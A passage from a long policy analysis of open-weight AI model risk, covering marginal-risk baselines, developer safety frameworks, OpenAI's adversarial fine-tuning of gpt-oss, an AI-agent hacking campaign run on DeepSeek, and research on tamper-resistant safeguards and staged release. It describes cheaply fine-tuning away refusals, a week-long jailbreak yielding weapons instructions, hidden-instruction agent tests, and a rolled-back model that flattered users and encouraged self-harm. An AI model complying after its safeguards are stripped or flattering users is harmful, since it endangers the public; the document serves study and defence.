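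The 2 percent also depends on who the attackers are. Zhang proposes that developers describe them by six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money matters for Kimi K3, for example, because the model needs an expensive server. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that in August the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 had not yet recorded an incident involving Kimi K3, which its researchers thought too expensive for hackers to run. A single figure for "an equal model without safeguards" therefore averages over attackers who can afford the server, such as a state agency, and those who can't, such as an amateur.

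Finally, the example assumes that no dangerous model is outside the safeguards at the start of the year. If an older open-weight model already creates a risk of 1 percent a year, the first-year total with a four-month lag is about 1.7 percent. Some of that risk would exist whatever the new model's developer did, and developers increasingly ask to be judged only on the rest.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

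Marginal risk is the additional risk a model creates, given what people can already do with existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents it as one way to assess open-weight models. An assessor estimates the risk to society with and without the release, and holds the developer responsible for the difference. If a new open-weight model can do only what three older ones can do at the same price, withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

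The reasoning is sound for a single decision but hard to apply. Zhang points out that assessors need a shared baseline to compare marginal risks and often struggle to establish one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. It also warns that a release-day comparison does not settle how much harm the model could later cause. People continue to fine-tune a published model and build tools around it.

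A more serious weakness appears when many developers apply the test one after another. Suppose each release may add up to 10 percent to the existing risk. The first raises it from 100 to 110. The second starts from 110 and may raise it to 121. After eight releases the risk is

100 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 214,

more than double the original, and every developer has stayed within the limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the same effect, in which small increases add up to a substantial overall risk.

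A regulator could instead fix the baseline at a certain date. If the limit were 10 percent above the January 2026 level, for example, only the first release would pass. This controls the total risk, but the second developer may have to withhold a model that adds little to what the first has already published. A regulator can use a moving baseline to judge whether blocking one release would help, and a fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk has become unacceptable. If it uses only the moving baseline, it could approve a series of increases that add up to a level of risk it would have refused to accept all at once.

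The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends testing open-weight releases according to how they compare with the best closed models. Releases that exceed those models would get the most intensive testing, those level with them a standardised evaluation, and those well below them lighter measures. But the best closed models improve every few months, so the baseline keeps moving. A model that trails today's leaders by eight months may be more capable than the leaders of a year ago, which went through their developers' strictest tests. It would still get only a simplified evaluation, even though it could do more harm than those earlier models.

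### What the frameworks let a developer do

Several companies have written a version of marginal risk into their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most explicit clause. If another developer releases a model with a highly dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that ability, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done so.
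- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information that supports this.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025. The company reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small, and it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause development if it lacks adequate safeguards but has no significant lead over its competitors.

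Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, is less specific. It says that some protections lose much of their value unless other developers also adopt them, and that Google's own adherence may depend on whether they do.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer do less testing if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment and been found acceptable or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to compare the two, which is easier if its weights are public. A rival's reckless new release would not meet these conditions, so a developer could not cite it to justify a lighter assessment.

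The worked example shows why the company clauses make sense. Once an equal model without safeguards is available, a signatory's safeguards protect the public much less. But it is hard to decide when a rival's model is comparable. GLM-5.3, for example, matched Mythos 5 on one hacking benchmark and was far behind on another. A developer that wanted to relax its safeguards could cite the first result, but it would have to consider the second if it took the word "rigorously" seriously.

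Even a comparable outside model may be harder to use, because it needs expensive hardware or a willing host, whereas anyone with an account can use a closed model. If a signatory relaxed its filters in response, people who could never have run the outside model would also gain access to what the filters had blocked. Nobody knows how firmly companies would apply their conditions. Zhang notes that the policies remain largely untested and may not hold under competitive pressure.

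### The gpt-oss decision

OpenAI reasoned this way in 2025, when it prepared its first open-weight language models in more than five years. In July, it delayed the release of the models, called gpt-oss, to test them further. Ordinary safety tests would have shown how the models responded with their refusals in place. Since anyone could remove those refusals after publication, OpenAI's researchers needed to know how harmful a capable attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

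They played the attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a system to find hidden text.

The researchers then compared the altered model with closed and open ones. The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for both biology and hacking. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b finished 1.2 percentage points behind o3 on a biology test of practical know-how and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimated score of a human expert.

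Zhang writes that OpenAI found that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, while *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that OpenAI saw no "substantially" greater danger than from existing models. Both can be true if the increase was real but small, which is how OpenAI described the result for biology. OpenAI released the models in August, two days before its more capable closed model, GPT-5. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) attributes the approval partly to gpt-oss being less capable than the best closed models.

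A strength of OpenAI's method was that it tested the altered copy, which is what outsiders would eventually hold, as well as the original. The comparison with other models is weaker evidence. When several models score close to a human expert, the test may be too easy to separate them, so a gap of 1.2 points could hide a larger difference in ability. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI measured against a baseline that keeps changing, under its own internal framework and without outside oversight. Within weeks, they write, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each of those releases raised the baseline for the next developer.

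OpenAI could not have reversed its decision to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared since. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. The paper contrasts it with OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which the company rolled back in April 2025 after an update made the model flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm.

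### Evaluations that developers did not publish

Few other developers have published anything like OpenAI's test. Casper and colleagues found little safety reporting for open-weight models, and gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported tests against tampering. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) had already found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model.

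Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. Independent researchers later found that its potentially dangerous abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that it refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. By then people had been able to download the model for months. Defenders can still learn about a model's risks from an evaluation done after release, but the developer can no longer use it to decide whether to publish.

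Some developers do better. *K2-Horizon* (2026), published in November, reports a safety evaluation of a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's despite the name. It tested each model on 88 English-language safety tasks, with 16,458 scored answers per model, and ran Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model on the same tasks for comparison. It also tested the family as agents on 311 tasks in closed-off environments. Some of these tasks made openly malicious requests, and others hid hostile instructions in the material the agent had to read. These tests mainly measure how a model behaves as published. To estimate the risk from altered copies, testers would also need to train away the model's refusals, as OpenAI did.

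The same weights can also behave differently depending on who hosts them. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the provider's filter on, with the official weights hosted by another company without a filter. The comparison makes sense because an assessment of the filtered service may not apply to the unfiltered copy. However, Agarwal had the model's step-by-step reasoning on in only one of the two cases, so the audit cannot isolate the filter's effect. The audit also has only one author.

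### Misuse that only a closed provider can see

Before release, an assessor estimates how people will misuse a model. After release, a closed provider can check that estimate against its own records. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the company could discover this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

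The developer of an open-weight model has no such records of what people do with their own copies, so it has nothing to report. Comparing published incidents therefore makes a closed provider that reports misuse look more dangerous than the open developer. A shortage of known cases is poor evidence that people are not misusing an open-weight model.

Researchers can still find weaknesses in open models, but their warnings may not lead to a fix. Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent a week getting past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Mindgard says the model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, and also wrote instructions for an assistant with even fewer limits. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no answer when CBS News published its article. CBS News does not report whether anyone checked that the instructions would work.

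### The attacks that ran on DeepSeek

The best-documented misuse of an outside model became known through its victims. On 29 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on Vapor Panda, its name for a Chinese espionage group it has tracked since 2021. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies.

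Vapor Panda used ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing network security that contains no model of its own. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a harness, software that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of what it has found and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. The group ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator chose the goals and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

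CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives a larger figure of about 140 compromised targets. That figure comes from what CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop, and it includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. A CrowdStrike executive said that hackers working by hand typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one intrusion the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens.

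The techniques were familiar. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory. It contained authentication keys that the body had probably never changed, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. Replacing the keys would have blocked that step, whichever model the operator used.

No developer agreement would have revealed this campaign in advance, because DeepSeek has none. CrowdStrike reconstructed the events from the attackers' infrastructure and recovered transcripts. The role of open weights is less clear. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have run models on its own machines to save money. If it used DeepSeek's online service instead, DeepSeek could have seen the requests, although no agreement obliged it to look for misuse or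 report it to Western governments.

The marginal risk is uncertain too, because ARTEX can also connect to closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which criminals can access with stolen credentials. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes an Amazon report on ARTEX agents that stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys. But a request made with a stolen key passes through the provider's filters, and the provider can cancel the key.

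An FBI alert of 13 November helps explain why attackers choose DeepSeek. On the ARTEX installations that analysts examined, Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible guardrails when a user presents the work as a security test. Kimi K3 was better at hacking, so a regulator who had assessed only the most capable outside model would have missed the DeepSeek models that dominated these installations.

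### When an open model is easier to assess

Supporters of open weights argue that evaluators can know more about a published model than about a closed one. An outside evaluator of a closed model depends on the developer for access, and the developer can replace the model at any time. Published weights stay fixed, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that evaluators can therefore test the same version, repeat one another's attacks and review the results as a community. It also cautions that comparisons between open and closed models should account for how much less outsiders can observe of the closed ones.

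AI Frontiers extends the argument to regulators, who can test an open model for hidden faults before anyone relies on it. Open weights also let evaluators run a worst-case test like OpenAI's without asking permission. Once Moonshot published Kimi K3, any institute with a suitable server could run the tests that UK AISI and CAISI could not run before its release.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that open models increase transparency and help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied days later. He disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic competes with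 those models.

The argument about inspection is right about measuring what a model can do. If several independent groups have tested a fixed set of weights with the refusals trained away, a regulator can have more confidence in their results than in one developer's account of a closed model. But the results may confirm that the model is dangerous, and a regulator can learn little from them about who is using it. The results also go out of date. ARTEX made DeepSeek's model more useful to an attacker without changing its weights, and the next harness or fine-tuned copy may add more.

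AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages. The events of October 2026 make that claim hard to defend for hacking. AI Frontiers also proposed that developers obtain outside evaluations and document their reasons before a release. That proposal doesn't depend on the claim, and it would fill many of the gaps that Casper and colleagues describe.

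### Why a stolen model allows neither check

A stolen closed model has the disadvantages of both open and closed models. Its developer cannot control the copy, and independent evaluators cannot download it because the thief has not published it.

If the developer discovers the theft and knows which version the thief took, it can test the original again with the safeguards off. This gives a reasonable estimate of what the thief could do on the first day. The test can't show how the thief has since fine-tuned the model, what tools it can now use or how many copies exist. If nobody discovers the theft, the assessment will not include the stolen copy. Before a theft, a regulator can only judge how well the developer guards the weights.

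## Building safeguards that survive publication

A published or stolen model keeps only the safeguards inside its weights. Researchers are therefore studying whether a developer can remove a model's dangerous abilities so that nobody can cheaply restore them, while keeping its useful ones. If this worked, governments could accept some open-weight releases they would otherwise want to stop, and a theft would do less damage.

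The condition "cheaply" is essential, because Casper and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards in any model. The practical aim is to make this so difficult that few people manage it. Tamper resistance, the degree to which safeguards in the weights survive deliberate alteration, is therefore measured by the effort needed to remove them, much as a safe is rated by how many minutes it withstands a burglar's tools.

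### Why refusals come off easily

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a collection of up to trillions of tokens. The developer then trains it on a far smaller set of examples to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous ones. This later training changes how the model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. An attacker can therefore remove the refusals without teaching the model any chemistry or programming, and usually needs only a little more training to do so.

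Removing a model's safeguards can take little money and data. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a 2023 experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of compute. Yang and colleagues needed about 100 examples for a similar result. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a case in which ten were enough. These models were older and smaller than Kimi K3, but so few examples were needed that data was clearly no obstacle. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

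Refusals can also disappear by accident. Several research groups have found that fine-tuning on harmless material weakens them, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less safe.

### Filtering the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it at all. The most thorough public test of this idea comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI. They wanted a model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons and was otherwise normal. Their filter had three stages:

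1. A language model went through 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and produced a list of telling terms.
2. A simple text search looked for these terms in every training document. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged the rest by their content.

For most of the training, the researchers skipped the third stage and discarded every document the search had flagged, 8.4 percent of the total. They preferred losing some harmless biology to letting dangerous material through. In one version, they used the classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

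They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

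The researchers next attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The best earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run many more. The researchers think that good training data is a bigger obstacle. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute, though nobody has measured how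 much harder. If one group published such a collection, the obstacle would shrink for everyone.

Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering training data works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filters can remove precise facts because those facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be rude or compliant. A developer who filters its data would still need the model to refuse harmful requests that filtering doesn't address.

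### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer that already has a finished model. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge afterwards. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, trains the model on a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones. The training keeps the model's internal activity the same on the harmless texts, but on the harmful ones it pushes that activity in a direction unrelated to the original, so that the rest of the model can't use it. Another method, RepNoise, pushes the activity on harmful texts towards random noise.

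When O'Brien and colleagues questioned the models without fine-tuning them, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice version. But it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. The filtered models' scores did not change after the same fine-tuning. Circuit breaking probably failed because it blocks access to the knowledge without erasing it.

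Other unlearning methods have the same problem. Inventors of defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack these defences, the best withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps and many fail within dozens. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

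O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive documents with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. Under attack, the models learned the real facts slightly more slowly, but many of the filtered models scored higher on the dangerous-knowledge test than before. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess.

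### Training against a simulated attacker

A developer can also rehearse the attack during training. The best-known method of this kind is TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It repeats these steps many times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the attack succeeded.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, while preserving its ordinary abilities.

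Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, express methods of this type as a single quantity for the training to minimise:

L(θ) + λ × R(θ′).

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will publish and θ′ for those weights after the simulated attack. L is low when the published model is safe and useful, R is low when the attack has failed, and λ sets how much R counts relative to L.

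The TAR paper claimed that its method was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its inventors tried. Qi and colleagues then retested it, varying the random seed, training software, learning schedule, prompt format and data, all of which an attacker can choose freely. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary of that work, small changes in the attack were enough to overturn the original conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run, and because in earlier tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged unrelated abilities.

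One weakness of TAR is that it needs a new simulated attack for every adjustment, so each attack has to be short. A real attacker can go on for much longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, from June 2026, proposes a method called PATCHER that runs longer attacks and uses each one many times. It records the total change that an attack makes to the weights, δ, and then trains the model to minimise

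α × S(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × S(θ),

where S is low if the model gives safe answers and α balances the two terms. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as published and with the attacker's change added to its weights.

PATCHER's inventors compared it with other defences on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each version on one of three collections of harmful requests and answers, then measured how often the model complied with a separate set of harmful requests.

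| Data used for the attack | Ordinary fine-tuning, no special defence | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56% | 91% | 18% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 92% | 37% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76% | 97% | 71% |

The paper's headline claim, a 67.5 percent reduction in successful attacks, comes from the first row. With Toxic-DPO the reduction is only about 6 percent. An attacker could choose that collection, so the last row is the most informative for a regulator. TAR did worse than no special defence. This is consistent with the earlier retests, but the inventors of a rival method ran this comparison and may not have set TAR up as well as its own inventors would have.

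Some methods are designed so that an attacker who succeeds in making a model harmful also makes it useless. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. SEAM adjusts the weights so that learning to give harmful answers reduces the model's ordinary abilities. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on an unrelated subject, in the hope that an attacker who reverses this will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

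### What filtering leaves open

Filtering has the best results so far, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of defences held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

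AI agents routinely search the web, so an attacker could have the model look up the text that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine without a model, so the model would add little. This is less reassuring if the person wouldn't understand the results. A model that knows no virology may also search badly, since human experts find better answers in their own field than novices do. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether missing knowledge has this effect in large models. The answer determines whether filtering removes most of the help a model could give or only makes the attacker look up the sources.

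Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter out, because a programmer repairing a flaw needs largely the same knowledge as a criminal exploiting it, and both need to understand ordinary software. A filter broad enough to remove the dangerous skill would probably make the model worse at programming, one of its main uses. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question. The evidence for filtering is therefore strongest in biology, even though the best-documented misuse of outside models is hacking.

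The results may also not carry over to larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues did not train those models to compete with others of their size, hold a conversation or act as agents. Larger models can learn more from fewer examples, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses may be enough to teach them dangerous knowledge. They may also piece it together from documents that are harmless individually. A filter for a frontier-scale model would have to work in many languages and on images as well as text. If it failed, the developer might only find out at the end of an expensive training run.

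OpenAI's researchers found that filtering had little effect on a larger open-weight model, gpt-oss, which they had fine-tuned to be dangerous. Casper and colleagues infer that success may depend on the details of the filter. They can't easily check this, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much compute they used for filtering.

### How to judge a claim of tamper resistance

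The developer has to choose a defence before publishing the weights, but the attacker can study them before deciding how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens if the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They repeated the attack at three learning rates, which determine how far each step moves the weights.

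The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences had made practically no difference after three passes through the data. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

The results for a defence called Vaccine on Llama 2 show how a weak test can make an ineffective defence look effective. The defended model had a harmfulness of 0.013 at release. The attack began with a learning rate of zero and increased it gradually over the first 337 steps. A tester who stopped after the first step would have measured 0.013 again and could have reported that the model withstood fine-tuning, even though its weights had not yet changed. By the end of the attack, its harmfulness had risen to 0.393. The model had also become more capable, with its score on general questions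 rising from 45 to 54 percent.

Stopping a test attack after 100 or 1,000 steps can mislead in the same way as stopping after one. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a remedy from research on attacks against image classifiers and other systems. The tester plots the attack's success against its length and checks whether doubling the length raises its success. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the test shows only that the defence delays the attack. The tester's budget should also match that of the strongest attacker who might share the result of an attack.

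Length is only one thing an attacker can vary. PATCHER's results depended heavily on the choice of data, and TAR's on details as minor as the random seed. Attackers can also delete some weights, store the model at lower precision, merge it with another model or manipulate its internal activity as it runs. Casper and colleagues note that nearly all research on tamper resistance has focused on fine-tuning. Since an attacker will keep the best of many attempts, testers should report the defence's worst result, not its average.

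A test must also measure what the model can still do. The table shows four of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues at the highest learning rate. Ability is the share of 600 general questions that the model answered correctly.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 45% | 54% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 57% | 50% |
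| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 46% | 26% |
| VAA, Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 43% | 38% |

VAA on Qwen3 could count as a partial success, because the attacked model scored barely above chance on four-option questions. But its harmfulness had peaked at 0.363 earlier in the run, and an attacker can save a copy at any point. VAA on Zephyr was the only defence that kept harmfulness low throughout, but it made the model much less accurate. Before any attack, the defended model answered 43 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 66 percent for the undefended one. Few developers would publish a model weakened this much while their competitors publish undefended ones.

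Finally, someone other than the inventor should repeat the test. TAR passed its inventors' tests but failed the retest, and Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes such checks easier by offering software for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards. But according to Casper and colleagues, neither this toolkit nor a similar one covers all the ways of altering a model.

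The study by Zloczower and colleagues also has gaps. They ran each attack with a single random seed and one set of harmful examples. They did not test TAR, filtering or any method that tries to erase harmful information, so their results do not show that those methods fail. They deliberately used a simple attack that was not tailored to any defence, so a real attacker could do better. A longer attack might also have defeated VAA on Zephyr.

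For now, a risk assessment should assume that an open-weight model's refusals are gone from the day it is published. The assessment can give some credit for data filtering if the danger is biological, the developer has published what it removed, and outsiders have tried and failed to restore the knowledge. It should give less credit if the model can search the web.

### What developers do in practice

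Hardly any developer has supplied such evidence. In a review published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, one per organisation. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in three sentences or fewer, and some of those passages were about later training rather than pretraining. None mentioned training for tamper resistance. A developer may do more than it reports, but a regulator can't rely on a safeguard that nobody has described. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous abilities when it evaluated its Llama models.

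Developers have little commercial reason to change this, since most of the benefit goes to the public. Filtering also takes effort and may remove useful knowledge, and some defences make the model noticeably worse.

A developer that doubts its safeguards could hold back part of the model. In a split deployment, users run some layers on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its servers, where it can still refuse service. The two sides must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Nobody knows how much that would cost them with a large model. The developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form, so they work only on requests it has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that current techniques can handle tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. They regard both arrangements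 as possible stages before full publication, during which the developer can watch for misuse and still decide against releasing the whole model.

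## Rules on publishing weights in the United States and Europe

An attacker can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, and hardly any developer builds in stronger protection. A government that considers a model too dangerous to publish therefore has to act before the developer uploads it. Most of the law that might allow this is new, and courts have tested very little of it.

### Six options for a regulator

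| Rule | Whom it binds | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nobody | Nothing before release | The public carries the whole risk |
| Disclosure | Developers within the government's reach | Dangers that the developer knows about and hides | Little money, but details may help attackers |
| Testing before release | The same developers | Publishing a dangerous model unknowingly | Weeks of delay, and enough skilled testers |
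| Staged access | Developers and the users they vet | Attackers getting the model as early as defenders | Vetting, monitoring and slower research |
| Licensing | Anyone who wants to publish a model above a threshold | Releases that the regulator refuses | Delay, legal challenges and an advantage for large firms |
| Prohibition | Domestic developers, or domestic users and hosts | New domestic releases, or open domestic use | Lost research, competition and customer control |

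A rule binds only people whom the government can punish. A developer in Beijing can ignore American and European rules unless it wants something from those markets, and no rule removes the copies that people already have.

Disclosure rules have advanced furthest in the American states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in May. All three emphasise public reports on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, and OpenAI (2026) supports them. A rule that requires only disclosure still allows a developer to publish a dangerous model, provided the developer describes the danger.

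A testing rule produces better evidence, but it stops a release only if someone has the power to act on a bad result. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that included independent tests every six months and lawsuits by the attorney general, while OpenAI endorsed a version with neither.

Under licensing, a developer needs the regulator's approval to release a model, so a regulator that has doubts can hold up the release. Under a prohibition, the developer can't argue that a particular model is harmless. A prohibition can apply to publishing weights or to using them. A ban on publishing by American companies would keep new American weights off the internet, but if American companies were banned from using Chinese weights, anyone who ignored the ban could still download them.

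### Staged release

Staged release divides the decision to publish into smaller steps. The developer can stop or turn back at every step except the last. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how this might work. The company, which has published two open-weight models called Inkling and Inkling-Small, proposes widening access roughly as follows:

1. Selected defenders can send the model requests, so that they can find and patch weaknesses early. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview.
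2. Vetted defenders can also fine-tune the model on the provider's servers, for example to build tools that detect attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's weights and internal activity.
4. The public can use the model through a monitored service.
5. Anyone can download the weights.

The second step lets users train the model on their own data, which is much of what they want from open weights. It also lets them do more harm than a chat service would, but the provider still holds the weights, can monitor what users do and can end their access.

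To move to the next stage, the developer needs evidence about the model and the world it enters. Testers ask which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can access those abilities and what it does once someone has removed the guardrails. They also ask whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out how much evidence should justify a step, what should halt progress or how to measure readiness, but it plans to publish criteria later. Until someone publishes criteria, a regulator could require stages but could not check whether a developer was ready for the next one.

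Inkling is the only case the company describes in detail. The company tested the models itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned copies of the models to comply with harmful requests. It published the weights because the altered copies were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. This comparison measures marginal risk against a baseline that changes as new open-weight models are released. It accounted for defenders' readiness only in that they already faced models at least as capable.

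The developer decides in this scheme, whereas Özcan and colleagues would give more of the decision to public bodies. National institutes such as UK AISI would set the risk thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and infrastructure, because formal international standards take too long to write. Developers would then choose how openly to release a model based on its test results. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, as with some medical databases. Others could use the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any of these forms of access.

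Restricted downloads are the weakest part of the proposal. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. A careless user of a medical database may leak some of its records, but a single leak of a model's weights has the same result as publishing them. The sandbox avoids this problem because the researcher never has the file.

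Staging also has to be quick. If the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, a competitor may publish an equally capable model before a developer finishes a year-long staged release. Defenders would still have had their head start, but withholding the weights any longer would protect few people.

### American law before June 2026

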